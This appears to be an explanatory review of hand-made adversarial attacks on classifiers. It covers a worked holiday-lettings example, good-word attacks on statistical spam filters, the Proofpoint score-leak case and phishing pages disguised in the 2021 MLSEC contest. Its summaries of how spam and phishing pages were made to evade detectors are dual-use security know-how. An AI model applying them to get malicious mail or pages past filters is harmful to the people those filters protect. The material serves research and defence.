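# Hand-made adversarial attacks on classifiers and scoring models, and how they are validated

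## What a hand-made attack on a classifier is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into wanted and unwanted, or photographs into kinds of object. A scoring model outputs a number, such as a credit score or an essay mark, that someone uses to make a decision. Both learn from examples, and a person can often make either one give a wrong answer by deliberately altering an input. In a hand-made attack, a person who cannot see inside the model and runs no optimisation software finds the alteration by insight and trial. Other attacks use an algorithm to search for it.

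### Score, threshold and margin

Most classifiers contain a scoring model. They turn an input into numbers that describe it (its features), combine those numbers into a score, and compare the score with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes.

Suppose a holiday-lettings site wants to keep party houses off its page of quiet cottages. Its classifier gives each listing half a point per bed, 3 points each time the phrase "hot tub" occurs, 2 for each "groups" and 1 for each "late". It subtracts 2 points for each "family" and 1 for each "walks", and it ignores all other words. The score is s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is the count of a feature and each w is its weight. The site rejects a listing as a party house when s(x) ≥ 6.

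A house with twelve beds, a hot tub, late check-out and a welcome for groups scores 6 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 12. Its margin, the distance between its score and the threshold, is 6 points, so an owner who wants the house on the quiet page has to lower the score by more than 6.

A training program set these weights by going through old listings that people had already labelled and adjusting the weights until the scores separated the two groups as well as they could. A neural network uses a much longer calculation to reach its score, and a classifier with many classes computes one score for each and picks the highest. In every case, the attacker has to shift a score enough to change the classifier's decision.

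### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately changes or builds to make a model give a wrong output, while the input's true label or merit stays the same. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first used the term more narrowly, for images with changes too small to see. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper who says he coined the term, argued for a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Under his definition, the change can be large and obvious, and the input still counts if the attack fails. He defines a mistake by comparison with correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people fall for optical illusions too.

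Papers disagree on whether an input must succeed to count as adversarial. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know about their targets, says it must. Goodfellow objects that a model's error rate on adversarial examples would then be 100 percent by definition, so it couldn't be used to compare models. Measuring success separately, as an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal), avoids this problem.

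An adversarial example differs from an ordinary error in that someone intends the model to get it wrong. When a convent guest house with fourteen beds scores 7 on the lettings site and is classed with the party houses, that is an ordinary error, because nobody set out to cause it.

It can be hard to tell whether an edit has fooled the model or changed the input's true label. If an owner takes out the hot tub, halves the number of beds and turns groups away, the lower score is correct because the property has changed. Research on images usually assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states this assumption openly. The assumption is unreliable for text, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

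In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to replace individual words in film reviews until a classifier's output flipped between positive and negative, while preserving the meaning. The classifier labeled 93.8 percent of the unaltered reviews correctly, and the workers flipped its output on 48.8 percent of the 170 reviews they tried. In a complaint about "one of the dullest movies", one worker replaced "dullest" with "simplest" and "boggles" with "amazes". This was a real adversarial example, because the classifier's output switched to positive while independent readers still rated the review 1.4 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). But readers found that only 58 percent of all the flipped reviews kept their original sentiment. Counting only those as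 successes lowers the success rate to roughly 28 percent. In the other flipped reviews, the worker had changed the sentiment, so the classifier may well have been correct.

Poisoning happens at an earlier stage, when an attacker tampers with the model's training data or its labels to plant a weakness in the model. An owner who secretly added party houses to the site's training data, each with "family" in the text and "quiet" as its label, would be poisoning the classifier. An owner who only rewrites her own listing is carrying out what the security literature calls evasion, which includes all hand-made adversarial examples.

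### Attacks by calculation and attacks by hand

In an optimised attack, an algorithm chooses the change. The best-known kind uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the score would change if each feature rose slightly. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates, and repeats. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, defined the task as finding the input with the lowest score within a set distance of the original. For a model that only adds up weighted features, the gradient is the list of weights, so the attack pushes the most useful feature to its limit and then starts on the next. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that would put an image into a chosen class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise is far less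 effective. A classifier still got 51 percent of handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while much fainter calculated changes reduced classifiers' accuracy to zero. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, credit the two groups with finding the gradient method independently, and trace adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004.

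Biggio and colleagues found that their gradient descent attacks on neural networks often stalled at the start, because the score was flat far from the threshold and gave no direction. They got the descent moving again by adding a term that pulled the input towards known legitimate inputs, which they called mimicry. A person can do a rough version of this by eye, by copying whatever accepted inputs have in common.

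MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Manual Modification* describes a hand-made attack as one in which the attacker edits the parts of the input that seem to help the model do its task, using trial and error until something works. A companion entry, *Craft Adversarial Data*, lists this method alongside algorithmic ways to achieve the same goal, and notes that the attacker may not care whether people can see the change.

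Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews that the crowdworkers attacked. Two of them flipped the classifier's label on 99.4 and 100 percent of the reviews, and the other two did worse than the crowdworkers, at 38.2 and 43 percent. The larger difference was in the number of queries, or inputs submitted to the target to see its output. Counting only successes that kept the sentiment, people needed 10.9 queries on average, and the algorithms needed between 293 and about 141,000.

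That comparison makes the people look slightly more efficient than they were, because it leaves out the queries used to highlight, on their screen, the words that mattered most to the classifier. The work was also slow, with a set of four reviews taking nearly two hours on average. Still, a target's operator can count queries, limit them and grow suspicious of them, but can't do the same with an attacker's labour. This may be part of why attackers outside the laboratory seldom seem to use gradients.

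### The manual procedure

The owner of the twelve-bed house first writes down her goal, a score under 6, and the changes she will allow herself. She may reword the listing and add anything true, but she must keep the beds, the hot tub and the welcome for groups, because her guests are looking for them. Without these limits the task would be trivial, since she could just leave out the hot tub. The site shows owners their score before publication, and she gives herself fifteen trial submissions.

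Next she probes the model by submitting the original for a baseline score, then changing one thing at a time. Some of the probes break her own rules, because she is only trying to learn how each change affects the score. The words she adds come from listings already on the quiet page.

| Change to the original listing | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| "late" taken out | 11 |
| "groups" taken out | 10 |
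| "hot tub" taken out | 9 |
| "garden" added | 12 |
| "walks" added | 11 |
| "family" added once | 10 |
| "family" added twice | 8 |

From this she guesses at the cue, the feature of the input that the decision depends on. She thinks the model counts the word "family" regardless of what it describes. The results rule out two other explanations. If longer listings simply scored lower, "garden" would have lowered the score, and it did not. If the model only registered whether "family" was present, the second "family" would not have changed the score, but it did.

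Human attackers seem to guess in much this way. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) reanalysed the film-review edits and found that people replaced emotionally charged words somewhat more often than the algorithms did (23 percent of replaced words, against 17 to 22). Their substitutes were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of three of the four algorithms. Most of the shift in the classifier's confidence came within the first six changes. The differences are modest and come from one dataset, but they are consistent with people forming an idea about the cue early and getting most of their results from it.

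The owner then edits the description to say that the house is family-run and near a family butcher, with family rooms and a family car park. She also mentions the garden and some walks. The test now gives 12 − 8 − 1 = 3, which puts the house on the quiet page. The house still sleeps twelve, has a hot tub and welcomes groups, so its true label has not changed.

After an attack succeeds, she removes the added details one by one to learn which ones it needs. Without the garden, the score is still 3. Without the walks, it is 4, which passes. Without one "family", it is 6, and the house is classified as a party house again. The attack needed only the four uses of "family". Someone who reported the first version might have wrongly attributed its success to the garden.

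The stripped version is also the weaker attack. Biggio and colleagues point out that an operator can easily stop an input that barely crosses the threshold by shifting the threshold slightly. If the site lowered its threshold to 4, the stripped listing would fail, but the version with the walks, at 3, would still pass. An attacker therefore has reason to keep some extra margin, while a tester who wants to explain the flaw needs the minimal version.

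So far the attack has been shown to work on only one listing. To confirm the finding, someone adds the same four words to other party-house listings that weren't used to develop the attack, and scores each listing with and without the words. Suppose there are ten. One already scores 5 without the words, so its place on the quiet page isn't evidence that the attack works. Of the other nine, seven start between 6 and 13 and drop below the threshold. The remaining two start at 15 and 17, too far above the threshold for an 8-point drop to bring them under it. The attack therefore works on seven of nine. One listing is certainly too few to confirm an attack, but how many are enough is a statistical question.

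### Threat models, surrogates and transfer

The owner began by writing down a small threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget. Claims about attacks mean little without one, because almost any model fails against an attacker who knows everything and may change anything. Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge further. An attacker may know some of the training data, the features the model uses, the type of model, its weights, or only the answers it returns.

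That range runs from white-box access, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the black-box setting the most practical, since it needs only the interface that ordinary users have. But some outputs reveal more than others. If the lettings site showed owners only "quiet" or "party house" instead of the score, every row of the table above would read "party house", and after eight queries the owner would have learned nothing about which words matter.

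If a target reveals little, or the attacker would rather not disturb it, the attacker can first develop the attack on a surrogate model, which is a copy of the target or a stand-in for it. Biggio and colleagues tested this on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. Their simulated attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not its weights, and trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target, a fifth as many as the target had been trained on. Attacks developed on the surrogate got past the target only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge. A manual attacker can do something similar without training a model, for instance by practising on a rival site with a similar filter.

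Surrogates depend on transfer, meaning that an attack made against one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues tested digits altered to fool one model on five others and got error rates from 2 to 87 percent, depending on the pair. They also trained two networks of identical design on separate halves of the data. Digits altered to fool the first network caused 5.9 percent errors in the second, against 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same strength. When the researchers amplified the alteration by more than half, the error rate rose to 43 percent, while equally strong noise caused 2.7 percent. Transfer is therefore partial and can require more distortion. These attacks were optimised; a hand-made one should transfer if the second model has learned the same cue, but this has to be tested on that model.

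### Why a good cue can be cheap to fake

A trained model can rely on a single word because that word was a reliable signal in the training data. Owners who wrote "family" really did let to families, and they had no reason to write it otherwise, since no classifier was yet being used on their listings. Training makes a model rely on features that correlate with the right label, regardless of how easy they are to fake. An owner can change a word for free, while altering twelve beds is expensive, but the training data don't record that difference.

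Accuracy tests will not reveal the difference, because the test examples usually come from the same period as the training examples, when the inputs were honest. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded that even models with excellent test results are not learning the concepts that make a label correct. They added that simple linear models have the same fault, though people had tended to blame it on deep networks.

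The PDF experiments show, in a realistic setting, that some changes are easier for an attacker to make than others. The classifiers counted structural keywords inside each file. Removing an embedded object and its keywords is difficult without corrupting the file, but adding new ones is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed their attacker only to add. Five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack most often added keywords that occurred mainly in legitimate files. Those keywords were good evidence that a file was legitimate only until attackers had a reason to add them.

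An operator can respond by training the model on the attacks themselves, or by making it require a closer overall likeness to legitimate inputs. Biggio and colleagues expect either remedy to cause some additional false alarms. For example, if the lettings site stopped counting the word "family", it would again classify the twelve-bed house as a party house, but it would also misclassify some large cottages that really do let to families.

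## Added words and exposed scores in email filters

Email filters gave spammers an early reason to fake the signs of legitimate mail. Statistical filters worked well at first, but *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that spammers soon learned to insert words typical of ordinary mail and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. The inserted words worked because of how the filters combined evidence.

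### From word counts to a score

The most popular statistical filter of the time was naive Bayes. It starts from two counts for each word, one of how often the word occurs in past spam and one of how often it occurs in past legitimate mail. For an email containing the words w₁ to wₙ, it estimates the odds that the email is spam by multiplying ratios:

odds = P(spam)/P(legit) × P(w₁|spam)/P(w₁|legit) × … × P(wₙ|spam)/P(wₙ|legit)

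P(w₁|spam) is the probability that a spam email contains the word w₁. The filter is "naive" because it assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, words occur independently of each other. This is false of real language, but it means that the filter can use a separate ratio for every word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = b + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

Here b is the logarithm of the starting odds, and each v is the logarithm of one word's ratio. That logarithm is the word's weight. A word more common in spam has a positive weight, a word more common in legitimate mail has a negative one, and a word equally common in both has a weight of zero. The filter blocks the email if the total is above a threshold. (Some versions also give a weight to each absent word, so adding a word swaps one weight for another, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.)

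Suppose a filter gives an email log-odds of +3.2 of being spam, or odds of about 25 to 1, and the threshold is 0. The sender adds words that each weigh −0.45. Seven of them bring the total to 3.2 − 3.15 = 0.05, which is still above the threshold. Eight bring it to 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4, and the email gets through. The sales pitch is unchanged, and its suspicious words still count in full.

None of the eight words is good evidence by itself, because a word with a weight of −0.45 is only about 1.6 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. But the formula treats the words as independent evidence, even though one person chose them all for one purpose. It also doesn't account for whether the words make sense together, so a jumble of them at the bottom of the email lowers the score as much as a sensible paragraph containing them would.

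The number of different words a sender needs depends on how the filter counts repeated words. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) compares POPFile, which counts every occurrence of a word, with SpamBayes and DSPAM, which count each word once per message. In the example above, one word repeated eight times would get the email past a filter that counts like POPFile, but the seven repeats would add nothing in a filter that counts like SpamBayes.

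### Choosing words without testing them

The sender still has to find words with negative weights, but the weights are hidden inside the filter. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tried two ways of guessing such words. They took one very short spam email, an advertisement for a spyware remover, and added between 10 and 400 words to it. They drew the words either at random from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with those typical of spam removed. For each number of added words, they generated 1,000 versions and ran them through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114.

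CRM114 blocked every version, and adding common words mostly moved its score further towards spam. Wittel and Wu suspected that the added text contained word sequences that CRM114 happened to associate with spam. SpamBayes did much worse. With 100 common words added, it classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and the other 57 as "unsure". Random dictionary words were much less effective. Adding 100 of them got no versions through, and adding 400 got 858 through.

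Wittel and Wu then added the original advertisement to SpamBayes's training data and repeated the test. With 100 common words added to the message, 735 versions still passed, and with 200 all of them did. SpamBayes doesn't simply sum its word probabilities, but the result is what one would expect from a sum. Training on the advertisement makes the few words in it more suspicious but doesn't affect the words the sender adds.

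Wittel and Wu tested thousands of versions of a single email, which is weak evidence about other spam, and they called for a larger test. Meyer, a SpamBayes developer who doubted the finding, reran the experiment and reported the results in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004), a message to the developers' mailing list. Adding 50 common words got 319 of his 1,000 versions past the filter, whereas none had passed with 50 words in the original test. With 100 words, 781 passed. This confirmed that the attack worked, but the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Meyer's starting email scored 0.93 on SpamBayes's scale, while Wittel and Wu's scored the maximum of 1, so his score didn't have to drop as far to pass.

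In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 emails that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later emails to different users. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter. Both add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, but maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10 percent of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam email was 1 point over the threshold. On that scale, adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

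Adding random dictionary words raised the spam score on both filters, because so much spam already contained random words that a word picked at random was more likely to look like spam than not. Words frequent in news reports, in written and spoken English or in online discussion groups did lower the score, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses came from ranking words by the ratio of their frequency in ordinary English to their frequency in a public archive of spam. With that ranking, 112 words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy.

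The ratio works well because it is nearly the same calculation that a naive Bayes filter makes from its own mail, so an attacker who computes it from public text has built a crude surrogate of the filter. But the lists did not transfer evenly between filters. Attacks using the news-based list needed only 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy, even though both filters had learned from the same emails.

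### Choosing words by testing them

An attacker who can send test emails to the filter can do better, even if it returns only "spam" or "legitimate". The attacker learns little from these labels when no single word can change the decision, as on the lettings site, so Lowd and Meek first found an email right at the threshold. Their program changed a legitimate email into a spam email one word at a time until the label flipped. The last version before the flip was just below the spam threshold, and the next was just above it. The program then added each dictionary word in turn to the version just above the threshold. Any word that changed the label back to "legitimate" had to have a negative weight.

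A slower version of the program also identified the strongest good words. It added a suspicious word to the barely-spam email and tried the good words again. Only good words strong enough to outweigh the suspicious word could still change the label.

| How the list was made | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
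| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Each word count is the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. These count as optimised attacks because a program chose the words, and nobody would submit 60,000 test emails by hand. But a person could make and understand each test email. The number of queries worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek judged 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

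The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat. It missed 31 percent less spam in ordinary testing, yet adding nine well-chosen words got half of its blocked spam through, compared with 29 words for naive Bayes. Its training had given a few words very large weights. The strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, enough to bring the median spam email almost two-thirds of the way to the threshold, while the strongest in naive Bayes had a weight of only −0.13. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a setting that kept the weights smaller, the attacks needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

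### Retraining, and filtering as a game

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their test, spam senders added words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 good ones until the email got through or they had added 100 words. Naive Bayes blocked 63 to 87 percent less spam under this attack, depending on how the list was built, and maximum entropy blocked over 99 percent less. After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters with extra copies of the altered spam, each blocked within 1.5 percent of the amount it had blocked before the attack.

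That is a strong result, but the senders in the test kept using the words that the filter had just learned to distrust, so the test doesn't show how the filter would cope with a new list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that an operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the training data. Blaine Nelson reported that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of SpamBayes's training emails could make the filter unusable, which is poisoning rather than evasion.

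Dalvi and colleagues treated this back-and-forth as a game between two players. The spammer loses points for every change to an email and gains points if it gets through. The filter's operator gains points for correct decisions and loses them for wrong ones, most of all for blocking legitimate mail. In their simplest version, the spammer loses 1 point for each added word and gains 20 for each delivered email. The spammer's best strategy is to add words, starting with the strongest, until the score falls below the threshold, and to give up on any email that would need 20 words or more.

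An operator who expects this can plan for it. When an email arrives that looks legitimate, the improved filter works out which spam emails the spammer could have cheaply turned into it, and adds up their probabilities:

P(this email arrives | spam) = sum of P(original | spam) over every original that the spammer would change into this email

If the sum is large enough, the filter blocks the email despite its good score. In the worked example, the disguised email has a score of −0.4 and contains eight words worth −0.45 each. Removing any one of them would raise the score to +0.05, over the threshold. This is typical when a spammer adds as few words as possible, because each added word is then needed to keep the score below the threshold.

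Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam emails and all 481 after the simulated spammer added words. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the improved filter missed 164 and ordinary naive Bayes missed 408.

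These figures assume that both players know each other's costs, and that the spammer knows the original filter's weights but not that the operator has improved it. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. The calculation could also fail against a less exact spammer. Adding twelve words to the example email for extra margin would bring its score to −2.2, where the calculation expects no spam disguised at low cost.

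When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, it never stabilized. Words the spammer overused stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they counted as legitimate again, and the spammer went back to using them. This happened partly because each new naive Bayes model learned only from the latest round of mail. Still, it suggests that a filter retrained only on recent mail may have to relearn the same words.

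Another kind of defence changes how the filter calculates the score. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes filters that use multiple instance learning. Their designers claim that these filters resist added words better than common filters do. Such a filter splits an email into parts, scores each one separately, and treats the whole email as spam if any part looks like spam. Words added at the bottom then don't change the score of the sales pitch at the top, although a sender could try to mix them into the pitch.

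### Proofpoint's visible scores

Lowd and Meek needed thousands of test emails because each one returned only a label. In 2019, Nick Landers and Will Pearce, two security consultants at Silent Break Security, showed that the task is much easier when a filter exposes its scores. Their target was Email Protection, a commercial product from the security company Proofpoint. They presented the work in a conference talk called *42* and published the code in a repository called Proof Pudding, which the AI Incident Database lists as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*.

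The product wrote its model's scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Mail programs normally hide these technical lines at the top of a message, but any recipient can display them. Outsiders could sometimes see the scores too. If a customer's mail server accepted an email for a nonexistent address and then returned it as undeliverable, the returned copy could include the scores.

According to MITRE's catalogue entry on the case, the researchers sent many emails through the system and collected the scores. They used correlation to pick the score that best reflected how safe the product rated an email. It ran from about 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in each email, ignoring word order. This gave them a copy they could query as often as they liked without sending Proofpoint anything. They used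 an algorithm to find the words that most raised or lowered the copy's score. With those results, they wrote malicious emails that got better scores from the real product.

Because the researchers could see the scores, they could use any email as a probe, even one that scored far from the threshold. The attack also combined automated and manual methods, which are usually kept separate. A program found the influential words on a surrogate model, and people used those words to write emails for the real target.

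Proofpoint accepted that the headers exposed scores but disputed how much this mattered. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), it said that the copied score was an intermediate value that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine that produced it was not used to detect viruses or malware. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. It advised customers to reject mail for non-existent addresses before it reached their own servers, which stops the returned copies. They could also remove the score headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the product less effective.

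The published accounts disagree about what the score did. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, says an email is marked as spam if its overall score is too low. Proofpoint's reply implies that improving this one score might not have changed what happened to the email. MITRE describes the result as a bypass of the live system, but its step-by-step account doesn't give how many emails were tried or what share got through. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders could copy a score and influence it, but much weaker evidence about how often they could get a malicious email delivered.

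### What the CVE number establishes

The case is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. The listing shows that someone reported a specific problem in a specific product and that the report was accepted. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes the problem in three sentences and lists versions up to 8 September 2019 as affected. It contains no test results, so a reader can't tell from it whether the attack worked on one email or thousands, or whether it would work on today's product.

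The catalogue's categories also fit the case badly. NIST files it under "Incorrect Comparison", a class of programming error, although the program seems to have compared everything as intended. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2019-20634*, lists the problem type as "n/a". Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The code accompanying its rating records a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it counts the leaked scores but not malicious emails getting through. It also marks the report as confirmed, which is stronger evidence that the leak was real than the CVE number is.

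Removing the headers fixes the leak but does not change the model's weights, so the same words would still raise or lower the score. An attacker would have to go back to finding those words through labels, public text or guesswork, which takes more work. The CVE number covers one product's exposed scores, and this record has no separate entry for the wider weakness that makes those scores useful.

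### How much of this applies to current filters

Filters that rely on word statistics remain vulnerable to added words. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* cites experiments in which adding or replacing words greatly reduced accuracy, while splitting up or disguising words had little effect. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a more recent version, the magic word attack, which still adds a few words to an email but chooses them automatically. An algorithm calculates which changes in the email's word statistics would fool one classifier, then looks for real words that produce those changes. Words found this way on one model also worked against several others, including a decision tree, a small neural network and a combination of models.

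Newer filters often use transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, which take account of the order and context of words. Proofpoint says it uses them in its email security products, and gives the example of "manager", which has a different role in "product manager" than in "manager, marketing". In such a model a word has no fixed weight and might help an attacker in one email but do nothing in another, so nobody can work out in advance that eight words at −0.45 each will cancel a score of +3.2.

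That makes the simple arithmetic useless against a transformer, but added text may still help spam get through. A transformer also learns from whatever separated spam from legitimate mail in its training data, and that may include ordinary-looking text. How much the added text helps has to be measured on each filter, and results from older models are a poor guide. Commercial products are even harder to judge from outside because they combine several engines and change their rules constantly. An email that gets past one engine may be caught by the next, and a word list that works may stop working within hours. If such a product shows its scores to senders, though, they can still measure the effect of each change they make, whatever kind of model produced the score.

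## Phishing-page detectors in a contest and in service

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank, shop or other well-known company so that visitors type in their passwords. Detectors score pages on their code, their appearance or both, and block those that score too high. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied attacks on such detectors in a contest whose organisers counted every query and in a month of logs from a detector in commercial use. Two of the six authors are academics, and the others work for security companies or Meta. They argue that criminals get past detectors with simple tricks rather than calculation.

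### The 2021 contest

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) held its first phishing track from 6 August to 17 September 2021. CUJO AI, the security company that built the detectors, sets out the rules in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). Contestants received ten made-up phishing pages and had to alter their HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page. Seven models estimated the probability that each page was phishing. For each page, contestants earned one point per model that gave a probability below 0.1, so the maximum score was 70. Contestants had black-box access and could submit as often as they liked, but ties went to the team with fewer queries. Submitting all ten pages to all seven models used 70 queries.

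CUJO AI expected a good trick to work on either every page or none, which would make the contest dull, so it made each model harder to beat than the last. The first model used all its features without caps. Each later model capped the values of more features, so contestants gained nothing by pushing those features to extremes.

An altered page also had to look exactly like the original. The contest software opened both pages in Chrome, took screenshots, and compared their hashes, short codes that change if the image changes at all. This kept the page's true label the same, since a victim would see the same fake login page. The check rejected an early attempt by Ryan Reeves, who finished third, because his method of embedding the original page drew it slightly differently. But a screenshot can't show whether the login form still works.

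The winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, began by submitting harmless pages, such as Wikipedia's. Three of the models passed them, but the other four scored them far above the 0.1 threshold. An operator who used that threshold with those four models would block many legitimate pages, so in this respect the contest was harder than evading a usable detector.

### How the entrants beat the models

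Kaspersky's two data scientists considered training surrogate models but decided that this would take too many queries. They relied instead on what they knew of real phishing pages, some of which hide their contents in Morse code or consist almost entirely of screenshots. Their first attempt was to hide a large block of Wikipedia text in the page, much as spammers add words to their messages, but it got past only three models.

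The team then encoded the phishing page as a string of meaningless characters and added a short script that rebuilt it in the visitor's browser. Some models still gave high scores. To test whether the script was the cause, the team submitted a page containing only the script. It scored 0.074 on four models and 0.19 on the other three, low enough for the team to conclude that the models were reacting to something else. They next guessed that the models measured how often each character occurred, which would make a long encoded string stand out. They scattered pieces of the string among verses from the Bible, and nine of the ten pages beat all seven models. The tenth was too large until they switched to a more compact encoding.

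Reeves went through a list of popular websites until he found one, Adobe's, whose home page passed all seven models. He hid an encoded phishing page inside a copy of that home page, with a script that removed Adobe's content and displayed the phishing page. Both solutions worked because the models read a page's code without running it, while a browser runs the script and shows the visitor the result.

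Phishers outside the contest use the same kind of trick. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Phishing e-mail with...an advertisement?* describes a fake login page with an encoded password form and reports that attackers do this quite often, though these attackers seem to have made a mistake in their script. The Center also found an entire phishing page under a single layer of simple encoding, in a file many times the usual size.

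In the contest's separate track on malicious programs, another Kaspersky team trained a surrogate neural network and used gradient steps to choose changes to the files. The changes fooled the surrogate and the team's other models, but five of the six contest models still detected the files. The team suspected that those models ignored the altered features or cancelled out the changes. It did better than with gradients by working out which features mattered and copying them from harmless files, but it finished only sixth because some altered files failed the contest's check that they still behaved like the originals.

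In the 2022 contest, the organisers trained some phishing models on the structure of the page after the browser had interpreted its code. According to Adversa AI, which ran another part of that contest, this stopped the older attacks. Kaspersky had already said that production systems don't rely on HTML alone, so the 2021 results show a weakness in detectors that do, but are little evidence of how often the attacks would succeed against a commercial product.

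### Queries and human hours

Four teams scored the full 70 points. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission records from the organisers and compared the teams' query counts with their submission dates.

| Final place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Kaspersky) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third (Reeves) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
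| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Kaspersky's attack used the fewest queries, 47 percent fewer than Reeves's. But Reeves worked alone and finished on day 12, while Kaspersky had two people and finished on the last day. Apruzzese and colleagues multiply days by people and conclude that Kaspersky, the winner, took eight times as long. That method gives 84 person-days for Kaspersky and 12 for Reeves, so the correct figure is seven times.

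Neither figure measures hours of work, because nobody recorded those. Kaspersky says its team noticed the leader's perfect score with 343 queries soon after entering, and so decided to use queries sparingly. But the records show that the second-placed team reached that score only on day 41, ten days after Kaspersky's first submission, and Apruzzese and colleagues find Kaspersky's account hard to believe. Seven hours after the 343-query solution, Kaspersky submitted nine pages that beat every model. The team may have spent weeks preparing them or done most of the work in a rush at the end. Query counts leave out this human effort, and the records don't show how much of it there was.

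The rules also affected the query counts. From day 12, everyone could see on the public leaderboard that they had to beat 608 queries. Kaspersky noticed that the last three models often gave identical scores, and saved queries by testing on only one other model, which it thought was the most sensitive. A phisher would bother to save queries only if the target limited or monitored them. Otherwise it makes sense to send queries freely and save time, as the fourth-placed team probably did. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that software sent most of that team's 9,982 queries with little human work.

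However, making many queries did not make up for the lack of a good idea. The ninth-placed entrant made 110,222 queries and scored 3 points. CUJO AI's own testers needed about 5,000 to get a perfect score, even though they knew something about how the system worked.

Comparing attacks fairly requires knowing the number of queries, the hours of work and the attackers' skill. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the hours from the time spent writing the attack's code, which a software project's version history can partly show. They admit that this is imperfect, and it would also miss most of what Kaspersky's team brought to the contest, since its members had learned about phishing pages in their jobs before the contest.

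### A month of uncertain pages

The contestants were security enthusiasts attacking models built for the contest. To see what criminals do, Apruzzese and colleagues studied an unnamed security company's commercial phishing detector. It uses several image classifiers to identify logos, compare a page's appearance with that of known pages, and find boxes where visitors type. Together they produce a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. The system blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends those with inconclusive scores to human analysts.

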